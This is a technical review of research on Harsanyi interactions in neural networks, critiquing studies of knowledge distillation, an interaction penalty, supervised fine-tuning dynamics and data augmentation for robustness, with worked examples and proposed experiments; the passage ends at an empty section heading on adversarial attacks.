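These values are inconsistent with the stated number of words. For $M$ interactions with Gini coefficient $G$, the entropy can't be below about $(1-G)\ln M$. (Any set of strengths is a mixture of cases in which the $k$ strongest interactions share the total equally, and each case has a Gini coefficient of $1-k/M$ and an entropy of $\ln k$.) Thirteen words have 7,099 complex interactions, so a Gini coefficient of 0.523 requires an entropy of at least 4.2, but the reported entropy for GPT-2-0.1B with KD is 3.75. Changing the base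 of the logarithm doesn't help. Base 2 raises the minimum to 6.1, and with base 10 the reported 3.94 for GPT-2-0.7B with ImitKD is above the maximum of 3.85.

Either Wang and colleagues calculated entropy differently from how they describe, or their inputs typically had fewer than 13 words. The second seems more likely. They write that they excluded stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), which would leave only five words in one of their examples, "What is the name of the largest red-light district in Amsterdam?" Yet the paper lists all eleven words as input variables. A Gini coefficient of 0.523 and an entropy of 3.75 would fit about 70 complex interactions with an ordinary spread of strengths, and six words have 57 while seven have 99. Comparisons between students still make sense if every student received the same inputs. But if the inputs were that short, "complex" might mean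 two or three words, not five.

### Overlap with the teacher

If distillation only made interactions sparser, the student might keep the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues therefore took the strongest 10% of interactions in the teacher and in the student and calculated what share of the teacher's also appeared in the student's. Two random selections would overlap by 10%. The main results, in percent, were:

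| Student | Base | KD | SeqKD | ImitKD | MiniLLM | GKD | DISTILLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-0.1B | 19.81 | 24.84 | 26.96 | 23.05 | 23.68 | 26.69 | 26.38 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21.96 | 25.24 | 26.48 | 21.47 | 26.54 | 25.23 | 25.71 |
| LLaMA-7B | 21.35 | 24.18 | 21.55 | 22.02 | 27.62 | 29.43 | 31.60 |

Standard distillation raised the overlap in GPT-2-0.1B from 19.81% to 24.84%. The increase is progress relative to chance, but about three quarters of the teacher's strongest interactions are still not among the student's strongest. The highest overlap among the seven students was 33.17%, for OPT-6.7B with MiniLLM. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2026) studied the internal components of networks and reached a compatible conclusion, that distillation preserves broad behavior but significantly changes the student's internal computation.

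ImitKD, however, slightly lowered the overlap in OPT-1.3B, and SeqKD left it almost unchanged in LLaMA-7B. Across all seven students and three thresholds (the strongest 5%, 10% and 15%), distillation lowered the overlap in 5 of 126 comparisons, all with ImitKD or SeqKD. Distillation therefore usually brings the student's interactions closer to the teacher's, though some of the increases are tiny and the paper gives no error estimates.

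Chance is also a lenient standard, because unrelated models could overlap by more than chance. Suppose that interactions of certain sizes tend to be strongest in every language model, so that the strongest 10% always come from the same half of the possible sets. Two unrelated models would then overlap by 20%, about as much as the base students do. Comparing a student with a teacher from a different model family would give a better baseline.

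A more serious gap is that the overlap tables contain no fine-tuned student. The teachers had also trained on the Dolly data, so a student could move closer to its teacher just by learning the same task from the same examples. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the five-point rise in GPT-2-0.1B came from the teacher.

### Is sparsity special to distillation?

Because the fine-tuned students had less sparse interactions than the distilled ones, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sparsification is a "unique mechanism" of distillation. SeqKD is a problem for this hypothesis. By their own description, it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated answers, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities. Yet SeqKD produced the sparsest complex interactions of all six methods in GPT-2-0.1B and the third sparsest in GPT-2-0.3B.

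Matching a teacher's probabilities therefore isn't necessary for sparsity. In SeqKD, as in the other methods, the teacher influences what the student learns, but it does so only through the text. A language model's answers tend to be more uniform than those of a group of employees. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* offers a similar explanation without using interactions, in which a more selective teacher leads the student to concentrate on a narrower range of outputs, gaining precision but covering less of the original variety. Sparser interactions could be a by-product of that narrowing.

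To test this, researchers could fine-tune identical students on answers that the teacher sampled with different amounts of randomness. If selectivity is the cause, less random answers should produce sparser interactions, and very random ones should produce students similar to those trained on human answers. A fair comparison would also measure the fine-tuned and distilled students at several points in training, because interactions change during fine-tuning, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*.

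### Which students perform better

All six methods are supposed to make interactions sparser, so sparsity alone can't explain why some work better than others. Wang and colleagues found that better students had sparser complex interactions and shared more of the strongest complex ones with their teacher. The correlation between this overlap and ROUGE-L was 0.81 (± 0.11) for complex interactions and 0.34 (± 0.12) for simple ones.

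If each correlation compares the six methods for one student, a value of 0.81 is borderline statistically significant by the conventional standard, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.98. The pattern recurs in several students, which is reassuring, but these aren't independent confirmations because the students all use the same methods and data.

One weak method, ImitKD, could also produce much of the correlation between sparsity and ROUGE-L score. In all three GPT-2 students, ImitKD had the least sparse complex interactions of the six methods. It also had the lowest ROUGE-L score in a comparison with SeqKD, MiniLLM and GKD. The relationship is less clear among those other three. In GPT-2-0.7B, for example, GKD's complex interactions were much less sparse than SeqKD's (a Gini coefficient of 0.510 against 0.565), but its ROUGE-L score was higher (26.96 against 26.50).

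The correlation with overlap is also hard to interpret because high overlap may just mean that the student imitates its teacher well, and it would be unsurprising for such students to perform better. By the matching property, interactions are a rewriting of a model's outputs on masked inputs, so a student that reproduced all of its teacher's outputs would have an overlap of 100% by definition.

The result for complex interactions also complicates the claim that they are mostly noise, which Wang and colleagues base on earlier evidence that complex interactions generalize worse. If they were all noise, copying the teacher's would not help. Wang and colleagues reply that a good student keeps the teacher's strong complex interactions and suppresses the weak ones. This is reasonable, but it means that what the student should discard depends on the teacher as well as the number of words in the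 interaction. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2025) even found, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Self-supervised Pre-training Methods*, that stronger complex interactions went with higher accuracy in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. Two of the researchers worked on both studies.

### The Complex Interaction Penalty

Wang and colleagues used their account to design an interaction penalty, the Complex Interaction Penalty (CIP), which adds the average strength of complex interactions to the distillation loss:

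$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{S \text{ complex}}\big[\,|I(S)|\,\big].$$

Exact calculation takes too long, so they used a sampled version, which added 3% to 11% to the training time of the GPT-2 models they timed. They gave this version a weight of 0.001 for every student and method. The fixed weight makes this a fairer test than that of the dropout penalty, whose weight varied from setting to setting.

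For four of the methods, the gains in ROUGE-L on the Dolly test set across the seven students were:

| Method | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.05 | 1.70 | 0.88 |
| ImitKD | 0.45 | 3.42 | 1.85 |
| MiniLLM | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| GKD | 0.08 | 1.17 | 0.43 |

All 28 scores improved. The smallest gains mean little on their own, because the models sampled their answers at random and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied across runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce 28 gains out of 28. Scores on three other benchmarks also mostly rose. One exception was GPT-2-0.7B with SeqKD, whose score fell from 23.71 to 22.21 on Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks.

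ROUGE-L probably exaggerates the largest improvement. The penalty raised the score of OPT-2.7B trained with ImitKD from 25.23 to 28.65, above its teacher's 28.00. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the answers relative to the reference answers, the student improved only from 42.73 to 44.36, while the teacher scored 59.85. The penalty brought the student's wording closer to that of the reference answers, but its answers were still much worse than the teacher's.

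ImitKD may also benefit from the penalty for a reason unrelated to complexity. It normally trains on the student's own answers, but the penalty adds the reference answers to training because it uses the student's confidence in them. This can't be the whole explanation, since MiniLLM also trains on the student's answers and gained less.

The penalty made complex interactions sparser in nearly every case, though in GPT-2-0.7B with KD the Gini coefficient hardly moved, from 0.5680 to 0.5681. If greater sparsity caused the gains in performance, the two should rise together. For the same four methods in the three GPT-2 students, the correlation between the rise in the Gini coefficient and the gain in ROUGE-L is 0.49, but it is about zero without ImitKD. In GPT-2-0.7B, the penalty raised the Gini coefficient of GKD by 0.063 and its ROUGE-L score by only 0.08. In GPT-2-0.3B, it raised the Gini coefficient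 of SeqKD by only 0.028 and its ROUGE-L score by 1.70. Twelve cases aren't many, but they don't support sparsity as the cause of the gains.

Wang and colleagues also varied the penalty weight for GPT-2-0.3B. As it increased, complex interactions kept getting sparser, but ROUGE-L and the overlap with the teacher first rose and then fell, so sparsity alone is not enough for good performance. They attribute the decline to a heavy penalty weakening even the complex interactions that the student should copy, though the way they calculate the penalty suggests a simpler explanation.

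### Simple interactions inside the penalty

The sampled version randomly divides the words into $m$ blocks and calculates interactions among the blocks. Every block must contain at least a third of the words to count as a complex set. This allows three blocks if the number of words is a multiple of three, and at most two otherwise. With thirteen words, each block needs at least five, so there can be only two blocks.

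Wang and colleagues write the sampled term as the interaction of all the words in the chosen blocks. Calculating that exactly would require masking every subset of those words. But they give the number of maskings as $2^m$, which is possible only if they mask or keep each block as a whole, so their penalty treats each block as a single word. Zhang and colleagues, whose sampling method they follow, treated groups of hidden units in the same way for the dropout penalty.

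For two blocks $A$ and $B$ that together contain all the words $N$, the penalty averages the absolute values of three quantities:

$$v(A) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq A} I(T)$$

$$v(B) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq B} I(T)$$

$$v(N) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset) = \sum_{T \text{ touches both}} I(T)$$

The first two lines are the matching property. The third follows by subtracting them from the total, which leaves every interaction with at least one word in each block. With blocks of six and seven words, the sums contain the following numbers of interactions:

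| Sum | All interactions | Simple ones (up to four words) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside A (six words) | 63 | 56 |
| Inside B (seven words) | 127 | 98 |
| Across A and B | 8,001 | 938 |

Every simple interaction, including the individual effect of each of the thirteen words, appears in one of the sums. In the first two sums, 81% of the interactions are simple. So the penalty also applies to simple interactions, despite its name.

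The running example shows the same thing. With $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c\}$ as blocks, the penalty treats $2a + 3ab$ as a single effect of 5. With $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, it treats $3ab + 4abc$ as a single effect of 7. Neither division penalizes only the three-way interaction.

If each of the thirteen words adds 1 to a student's output and no words interact, the exact penalty is zero because there are no complex interactions. The sampled penalty, however, is (6 + 7 + 0)/3, or about 4.3. It pushes the student to reduce the effect of single words instead of keeping simple interactions.

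This holds for any student. The three quantities always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the total effect of the instruction's words on the student's confidence in the reference answer. Their average absolute value therefore can't be less than a third of that effect:

$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{CIP}} \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big|v(N) - v(\emptyset)\big|.$$

The sampled penalty can reach zero only if the instruction as a whole has no effect on this confidence. With a large enough weight, the penalty rewards the student for ignoring the instruction, which alone would make performance collapse, whether or not complex interactions are useful. With a small weight, it may act as a general regularizer that keeps the student from reacting too strongly to any part of the instruction, somewhat like training on partly masked instructions.

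Complex interactions can also cancel within the sums. If one interaction across the blocks is +5 and another is −5, they add to zero, so the penalty doesn't weaken either one for that division of the words. The rise in sparsity shows that complex interactions do change under the penalty, but Wang and colleagues give no matching figures for simple interactions, so the change may not be specific to complex ones.

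Measuring the instruction's total effect at each penalty weight would help distinguish between the two explanations of the decline. If this effect shrinks as performance falls, the student is learning to ignore its instructions. If it stays the same while the strong complex interactions disappear, Wang and colleagues' explanation is more convincing.

A penalty could also target only complex interactions. One would choose five words at random, keep the other words masked, and run the student on all 32 maskings of the five to compute a single Harsanyi interaction. Two blocks need only four runs, but training could apply the new penalty to just a few examples in each batch. As a control, a second group of students would get the same penalty on interactions of one or two words. If distillation works by discarding complex interactions, penalizing the five-word interactions should improve the students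 more than penalizing the smaller ones.

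## Supervised fine-tuning as brief noise removal followed by over-fitting

In the distillation study, students trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning had less sparse interactions than the distilled ones. In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions throughout fine-tuning and found that it quickly removes many of them, which appears to be the opposite result. Their team is different from the one that studied dropout, although Quanshi Zhang belongs to both.

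Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why findings on fine-tuning conflict. Some studies report that it makes language models better at following instructions and at tasks they haven't seen. Others report that it ties a model to the format of its training task, teaches it to copy a stronger model's style without the underlying ability, or makes it forget earlier knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has two stages. A short first stage removes many interactions whose effects cancel out, which helps. A long second stage adds interactions that generalize poorly, which is over-fitting.

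The findings may not conflict, because a model can get better at following instructions while getting worse at something else. The two stages would explain any conflict if models were trained for longer in the studies that found harm than in the others, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare the training lengths.

### Seven fine-tuning runs

The experiments covered five models and three datasets:

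| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | About 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with emotions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | Legal questions and answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | Instructions and answers written by employees | Gemma-3-4B |

All training used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices had rank 8, the peak learning rate was 0.0001, and each model went through its dataset 30 times in batches of 64 examples.

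The developers of all five models had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The experiments therefore can't show whether fine-tuning adds reliable interactions to a model that has only learned to continue text, and much of the favorable evidence on fine-tuning comes from such models.

To measure interactions, Zhang and colleagues masked a handful of words in each prompt and took the log-odds of the first token of the correct response as the model's output. This makes sense for an emotion label, but a free-form answer in the Dolly data may start with a word like "The", which carries little information about the answer.

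They also allowed OR interactions, which contribute when at least one variable in the set is unmasked. The ten-patch sky rule then needs one OR interaction instead of 1,023 AND interactions. Many mixtures of AND and OR interactions match the same outputs, so an optimizer searches for the mixture with the smallest total strength. This typically leaves 50 to 150 salient interactions per input.

### Removed, preserved and new interactions

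Let $\Omega_t$ be the set of salient interactions after $t$ training steps. Zhang and colleagues sort interactions into removed ($R_t$), preserved ($P_t$) and newly emerged ($E_t$):

$$R_t = \Omega_0 \setminus \Omega_t, \qquad P_t = P_{t-1} \cap \Omega_t, \qquad E_t = \Omega_t \setminus P_t.$$

They judge each group by two measures. The first is the share of its total strength that comes from generalizable interactions. An interaction $S$ counts as generalizable ($G_S = 1$, otherwise 0) if a second language model, fine-tuned on the same data, also has it with the same sign:

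$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_S |I_S|\, G_S}{\sum_S |I_S|}.$$

The second measure is the share of strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel:

$$\rho = \frac{\big|\sum_S I_S\big|}{\sum_S |I_S|}.$$

Suppose a model computes $2a + 3ab + 4abc - 5bc$ with all inputs set to 1, and a second model shares only the first two terms. Then $\gamma$ is 5/14, or 36%, and $\rho$ is 4/14, or 29%. If fine-tuning deletes the term $-5bc$, $\gamma$ rises to 56% and $\rho$ to 100%.

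The results were similar across the runs:

| Group | Typical size | Generalizable share | Share left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Large | About 0 | About 0 |
| Preserved | Small | Over 50% in most cases | Highest |
| New, first stage | Smaller | Higher | Higher |
| New, second stage | Large | Lower | Lower |

The model lost nearly all of the removed interactions in the first stage and gained most of the new ones in the second. The set of preserved interactions settled within the first 1,000 steps, and those interactions mainly grew stronger afterward.

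The definitions contribute to this pattern because the preserved set can only shrink. An interaction that falls below the threshold, even slightly, can never rejoin it. If the interaction recovers, it counts as newly emerged, although the model had it before fine-tuning. Weak interactions that fluctuate around the threshold therefore move into the "new" group over time. Counting an interaction as new only if it was absent before fine-tuning would avoid this.

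### Are the removed interactions noise?

Zhang and colleagues call the removed interactions noise because hardly any appear in the second model and their effects cancel. Neither reason is conclusive.

The second model has also been fine-tuned, so an interaction that both models originally shared would count as not generalizable if fine-tuning removed it from both. A $\gamma$ near zero could therefore mean that fine-tuning erased interactions the models had in common, which would be forgetting rather than noise removal. Comparing the removed interactions with the second model's interactions before fine-tuning would help to distinguish these explanations. For the legal data, the second model also came from the same family as the first. The Dolly data had no second model, so only $\rho$ was available.

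Interactions can also cancel when a model has learned a correct rule. Suppose a model has to detect disappointment in the phrase "not good". The word "good" alone lowers the log-odds by 2, "not" alone has no effect, and together they raise the log-odds by 2. The interaction between the two words is therefore +4, which partly cancels with the −2 from "good", so $\rho$ is 2/6, or 33%. A model that ignored negation would get the phrase wrong but have a $\rho$ of 100%.

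The measure also depends on how many interactions a group contains. If all interactions have the same strength and random signs, 38% remains uncancelled on average in a group of four, but only 8% in a group of 100. The few interactions that emerge in the first stage could therefore score higher than the many in the second without being any more reliable. The plots also exaggerate the decline, because they start both curves for new interactions at 100% by convention, before any exist. Comparing each group with a randomly signed set of the same size would correct for the difference in group size.

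Zhang and colleagues give three further checks that preserved interactions form the "backbone" of the model's predictions. These interactions cancel less, each contributes more on average, and they give a lower test loss when used alone to predict the target token. However, all three results depend on the sum of the signed effects, so they largely repeat the cancellation result. For example, if the removed interactions add up to zero, using them alone gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, regardless of how they arose, while preserved interactions that add up to 3 give a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.05.

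### How short is the first stage?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a few examples are enough to remove much of the noise, and that collecting large datasets for fine-tuning may add little. Their own settings make this doubtful. In batches of 64, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, which is more than all of GoEmotions and over four passes through the Dolly data. If the first stage lasts that long, it is short only compared with 30 passes through the data.

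Most of the second stage therefore repeats examples the model has already seen, so over-fitting is unsurprising. A larger dataset is a standard remedy. A fair test of the claim about data would fix the number of steps and vary the number of distinct examples.

The boundary may also depend on the learning rate, which rises during the first 10% of training. Thirty passes through 58,000 comments take about 27,000 steps, so the learning rate at step 1,000 is only about 37% of its peak. With a different schedule, the first stage could end much earlier or later.

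### The two phases of ordinary training

The two stages resemble an earlier account of networks trained from scratch. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions throughout training in networks that classified images, film reviews and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized sets of input variables. Random weights should produce this pattern because ten variables, for example, form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase, interactions within medium and large sets weakened and those within small sets strengthened. In the second, the networks learned interactions within larger and larger sets.

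Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, provide a mathematical explanation. They treat training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's weights, and assume that this noise disturbs an interaction of size $|T|$ with variance $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$. At each noise level, the network learns the weights that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(y_S - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T\big)^2\Big] + \sigma^2 \sum_T 2^{|T|} w_T^2,$$

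where $y_S$ is the fully trained network's output when only the variables in $S$ are unmasked. The second term is a penalty that doubles with each additional variable. Applied to the running example $2a + 3ab + 4abc$, the formula gives these weights:

| Noise level $\sigma^2$ | $a$ | $ab$ | $abc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 2.07 | 2.83 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 1.83 | 3.32 | 2.98 |
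| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single-variable effect is already close to its final value at the highest noise level, while the three-way interaction is the last to approach its own. (At high noise levels the formula also gives some weight to sets whose final weight is zero, such as $b$ alone.) This covers the second phase. Ren and colleagues explain the first phase as the network moving from its random starting interactions to the solution for high noise.

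The theoretical distributions matched the measured ones well, but Ren and colleagues computed them from the trained network's final interactions and chose the noise level that gave the best match at each point in training. The match shows that a single shrinking noise level can describe the path to a known endpoint, but it can't predict when the second phase will begin or how large the interactions will become.

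The proof doesn't apply to fine-tuning either. The initial interactions in a network with random weights are noise by construction, so removing them can only help. But a pre-trained language model has already learned its interactions from text, and some of the ones that fade during fine-tuning may have been useful for other tasks.

Part of the apparent removal could also come from the threshold. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if its strength reaches 3% of the average change in output between the fully masked and the unmasked input. Suppose this change grows from 10 to 20 during fine-tuning because the model becomes more confident. The threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so an interaction with a constant strength of 0.5 is no longer counted. If the fine-tuning study used a similar rule, some of the interactions it counted as removed may be as strong as before. Repeating the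 count with a fixed threshold would show how many are.

### Stopping at the end of the first stage

If the second stage only adds over-fitting, training should stop when it begins. Zhang and colleagues say that interactions offer "a more principled criterion for early stopping" and that their method can identify the stopping point for a given model. In principle, one could measure interactions at regular checkpoints and stop once removals level off and new interactions start to accumulate. But Zhang and colleagues don't give a threshold for stopping, and they mark the two stages on curves from completed runs. The turning point is easy to see on those curves, but during training a brief pause in removals could be mistaken for it.

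They also don't test the criterion against the usual one of stopping when the loss on held-out validation examples starts to rise. They report that the growth of new interactions correlates strongly with the growing gap between training and test loss. This supports the over-fitting interpretation, but the loss may already show the same over-fitting with much less computation. Computing the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds, so 100 inputs would take around an hour at every checkpoint, and calculating $\gamma$ requires fine-tuning a second language model. Computing validation loss takes only one run of the model per example.

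The earlier work on ordinary training doesn't provide a signal independent of the loss. Zhang and colleagues (2024) set the boundary between the phases where the gap between training and test loss began to grow, then found that most networks had only very small interactions just before it.

In the same study, test accuracy kept rising in the second phase because the networks learned useful and over-fitted interactions at the same time. Stopping at the start of that phase would therefore have given lower accuracy. If fine-tuning is similar, the best stopping point lies somewhere inside the second stage, and knowing when that stage starts isn't enough to find it.

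Ren and colleagues suggest a narrower use that seems more promising, which is to find the training examples a network is over-fitting and drop them from training. Interactions could reveal these examples because each interaction belongs to a single input, whereas an average validation loss can't identify individual examples. A simple baseline for comparison would be to drop examples whose individual training loss is unusual. Ren and colleagues don't report an experiment with either method.

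A useful test for fine-tuning would fix both stopping rules in advance, apply them to the same runs, and compare the resulting models on held-out examples and unrelated tasks. The unrelated tasks matter because the two-stage account is supposed to explain harms such as forgetting, which can go undetected in the loss on the fine-tuning data.

### The conflict with the distillation study

Wang and colleagues found lower sparsity in fine-tuned students than in distilled ones. This is compatible with the fine-tuning study, because fine-tuning could remove many interactions and distillation even more. But Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that only distillation causes sparsification, which is hard to reconcile with widespread removal during fine-tuning.

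The most likely reason why the removal doesn't show up in the distillation study is that the two teams measured at different times. In the distillation study, Wang and colleagues trained for 10 or 20 passes through the Dolly data and kept the checkpoint with the best ROUGE-L score on validation examples. In the fine-tuning study, the first 1,000 steps correspond to just over four passes through the same data. If the best checkpoints came later than that, the fine-tuned students would already have gained many new interactions, hiding any earlier removal. However, the two studies used different models, batch sizes and learning rates, so their stages may not occur at the same points in training.

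The difference in measures probably matters less. Zhang and colleagues count salient AND and OR interactions, while Wang and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient and entropy of AND interactions only. But if many interactions vanish while the preserved ones grow, the Gini coefficient should usually rise too. The choice of output could matter more, because the fine-tuning study scores only the first token of the response, while the distillation study scores the entire reference answer. Fine-tuning might simplify how a model begins its answer without simplifying the rest.

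The starting models also differed. The distillation study compared its students with models that had no instruction training, while the fine-tuning study started from models that had already had a lot of it. Fine-tuning might add useful interactions to models without instruction training but mostly remove interactions from models that already have it. The distillation study also combined distillation with ordinary training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. If the fine-tuned students didn't get this extra text, that difference could explain part of their lower sparsity.

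None of this fully explains why SeqKD students have sparse interactions, because the same measures and the same rule for choosing checkpoints were used for the other fine-tuned students. The most likely cause is still the uniformity of the teacher's answers, unless the SeqKD students' best checkpoints came earlier.

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is distillation with sampled tokens. Standard distillation minimizes the average of $\log \pi_T(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the tokens $y$ that the teacher might produce, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Replacing the average with its value at one sampled token, and dropping the first term because it doesn't depend on the student, leaves $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

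Training on the teacher's sampled answers is equivalent to distillation on average only if the samples are fresh. Suppose the teacher gives "beginner" a probability of 60% and "novice" 40%, and the recorded answer contains "beginner". Distillation keeps pulling the student towards 60%, but repeated passes over the recorded answer push it towards 100%. This might explain why fine-tuning has a long over-fitting stage that distillation largely avoids. But it also implies that SeqKD should over-fit in the same way when its answers stay fixed, so the sparsity of SeqKD students suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

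One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train copies of a single model without instruction training on the Dolly data in four ways: on the employees' answers, on fixed teacher answers, on teacher answers sampled anew for each pass, and on the teacher's full probabilities. They would measure all four copies every few hundred steps, using both teams' measures and the same scored output, to see whether early removal happens in all of them. If only the copies trained on fixed answers later gain large interactions, repetition is the cause. If the copy trained on the employees' answers gains far more of them than the copy trained on fixed teacher answers, the variety of the text matters more.

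## Data augmentation, adversarial training and self-supervised pre-training

Researchers say that dropout, distillation and brief fine-tuning help by weakening or removing interactions. With data augmentation, adversarial training and self-supervised pre-training, they say some interactions also grow stronger, but they disagree about which ones. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its examples. Adversarial training uses copies altered to make the network fail. Self-supervised pre-training trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in a hidden part of an image, before it learns its real task.

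### Six augmentations and their context orders

Cutout masks a random square of each training image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and PixMix blends in artificial patterns such as fractals. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Augmentation from a Robustness Perspective*, measured pairwise interactions in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with these three augmentations and three others. Their measure is the strength of pairs at context order $m$, relative to the average over all context orders:

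$$J^{(m)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,|I^{(m)}_{ij}(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_{m'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,|I^{(m')}_{ij}(x)|}.$$

All six augmentations lowered $J$ at low context orders and raised it at middle and high orders. PixMix, the best of the six for robustness overall, had the lowest $J$ at low orders and the highest at high orders. Liu and colleagues infer that a robust network needs middle- and high-order interactions, though their paper's conclusion mentions only the middle orders and describes a shift away from the high ones.

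Because $J$ always averages 1, a fall at some orders forces a rise at others. Augmentation would therefore produce the same curves if it weakened only the low-order interactions.

### Mixup as the sum of two games

Liu and colleagues also derive the effect of Mixup, which turns images $x_0$ and $x_1$ into $\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_1$. In game theory, if the payoff of one game is the sum of the payoffs of two others for every set of players, its interactions are also the sums of theirs. Liu and colleagues assume that the two images are independent and treat the blend as such a sum:

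$$I^{(k)}_{\text{mixed}} = I^{(k)}_{1} + I^{(k)}_{2}.$$

The rule requires the outputs to add up, but Mixup adds the inputs. Blending an image with itself gives back the same image, yet the formula doubles its interactions. The formula can also miss interactions. Suppose a network computes $3ab$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in one image and $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ in the other. Neither image has an interaction, so the formula gives zero. But an equal blend has $a = b = 0.5$, so its interaction is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

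A weighted average of the two interactions would be more reasonable, because Mixup also blends the labels and so pushes the network's output for a blended input toward the same blend of its outputs for the two original inputs. But a network that did this for every pair of inputs would be a linear function plus a constant, which has no interactions.

The conclusion depends more on two other assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that blending weakens interactions among few patches, because it obscures fine texture, and that interactions among many patches survive and the second image strengthens them. These assumptions amount to the claimed result, since the algebra before them only groups the interactions by size. The derivation also treats the network as fixed, as the dropout proofs do, while the measurements compare networks after training.

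### Which augmentations make a network robust?

An earlier paper from the same university, *MixBoost* (Liu, Jiang and Wang, 2022), lists error rates for the same six augmentations. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the network's loss. The errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
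|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 4.0 | 25.1 | 85.7 |
| Cutout | 3.6 | 25.9 | 96.0 |
| Mixup | 4.2 | 21.0 | 93.3 |
| CutMix | 4.0 | 26.5 | 92.1 |
| AutoAugment | 3.9 | 22.2 | 95.1 |
| AugMix | 4.3 | 12.4 | 86.8 |
| PixMix | 3.4 | 8.0 | 78.7 |

Only PixMix made networks more robust to attacks than the baseline, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although both papers state that the augmented networks are more robust. The other five augmentations also shifted the interactions from low to higher context orders but made attacks more successful, so this shift is not enough to protect a network from attack. Explaining robustness by the shift works better for corrupted images, where four of the six augmentations reduced the error.

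Liu and colleagues nevertheless propose to estimate robustness from interactions alone, with a score that compares middle orders with low ones:

$$\text{AMRIS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\max J - \min J}\cdot\frac{\sum_{m=bn}^{cn} J^{(m)}}{\sum_{m=0}^{an} J^{(m)}}}.$$

The score's correlation with most robustness measures on CIFAR-10 was above 0.9. But the researchers chose the boundaries $a$, $b$ and $c$ by searching for the values that gave the highest average correlation with those measures. To count as a prediction, the score would have to rank new augmentations correctly with its boundaries already fixed.

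### The MixBoost loss

Having found the strongest high orders in the most robust network, the *MixBoost* team designed a loss to suppress high orders. Their reason was that people seem to recognize images from middle-order information, while networks favor low and high orders. The method augments an image, masks random patches of it, and runs the network on both the masked and unmasked versions. If $\hat y$ and $\hat y_{\text{mask}}$ are the two sets of class scores, the loss is

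$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \lambda\, H\big(P(\hat y - \hat y_{\text{mask}})\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $P$ presumably converts scores into probabilities. Entropy is highest when the difference is the same for every class, which means that the two versions get the same prediction. So the loss trains the network to give the same answer when most of the image is missing.

The difference between the two outputs contains every Harsanyi interaction that lost at least one patch. At a mask rate of 70%, the best value in the search, masking removes a single-patch effect 70% of the time, a pair 91% and a triple 97%. The loss therefore acts on single patches almost as much as on large sets, and does not specifically target high-order interactions.

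The measured $J$ did fall at the high orders, and it rose at the middle ones. The team calls this the "long-rope effect", after the way a shake at one end of a rope travels along it. The rise is partly arithmetic, because $J$ has to rise somewhere when it falls at the high orders.

The loss made networks more robust. Without PixMix, it cut the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 85.7% to 71.7% and left the clean error at 4.0%. Added to PixMix, it cut the attack error from 78.7% to 68.4% and the clean error from 3.4% to 3.0%. With three other augmentations, it cut attack errors by 7 to 9 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 without PixMix, however, the clean error rose from 20.5% to 21.1%.

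These gains support training for consistent answers under masking, but not a particular context order. The best mask rate also depended on the goal. As the rate fell from 90% to 40%, robustness to attack declined, while the error on corrupted images fell and then rose. When the team penalized low or middle orders instead, the network did not train properly.

### Adversarial attacks and high context orders

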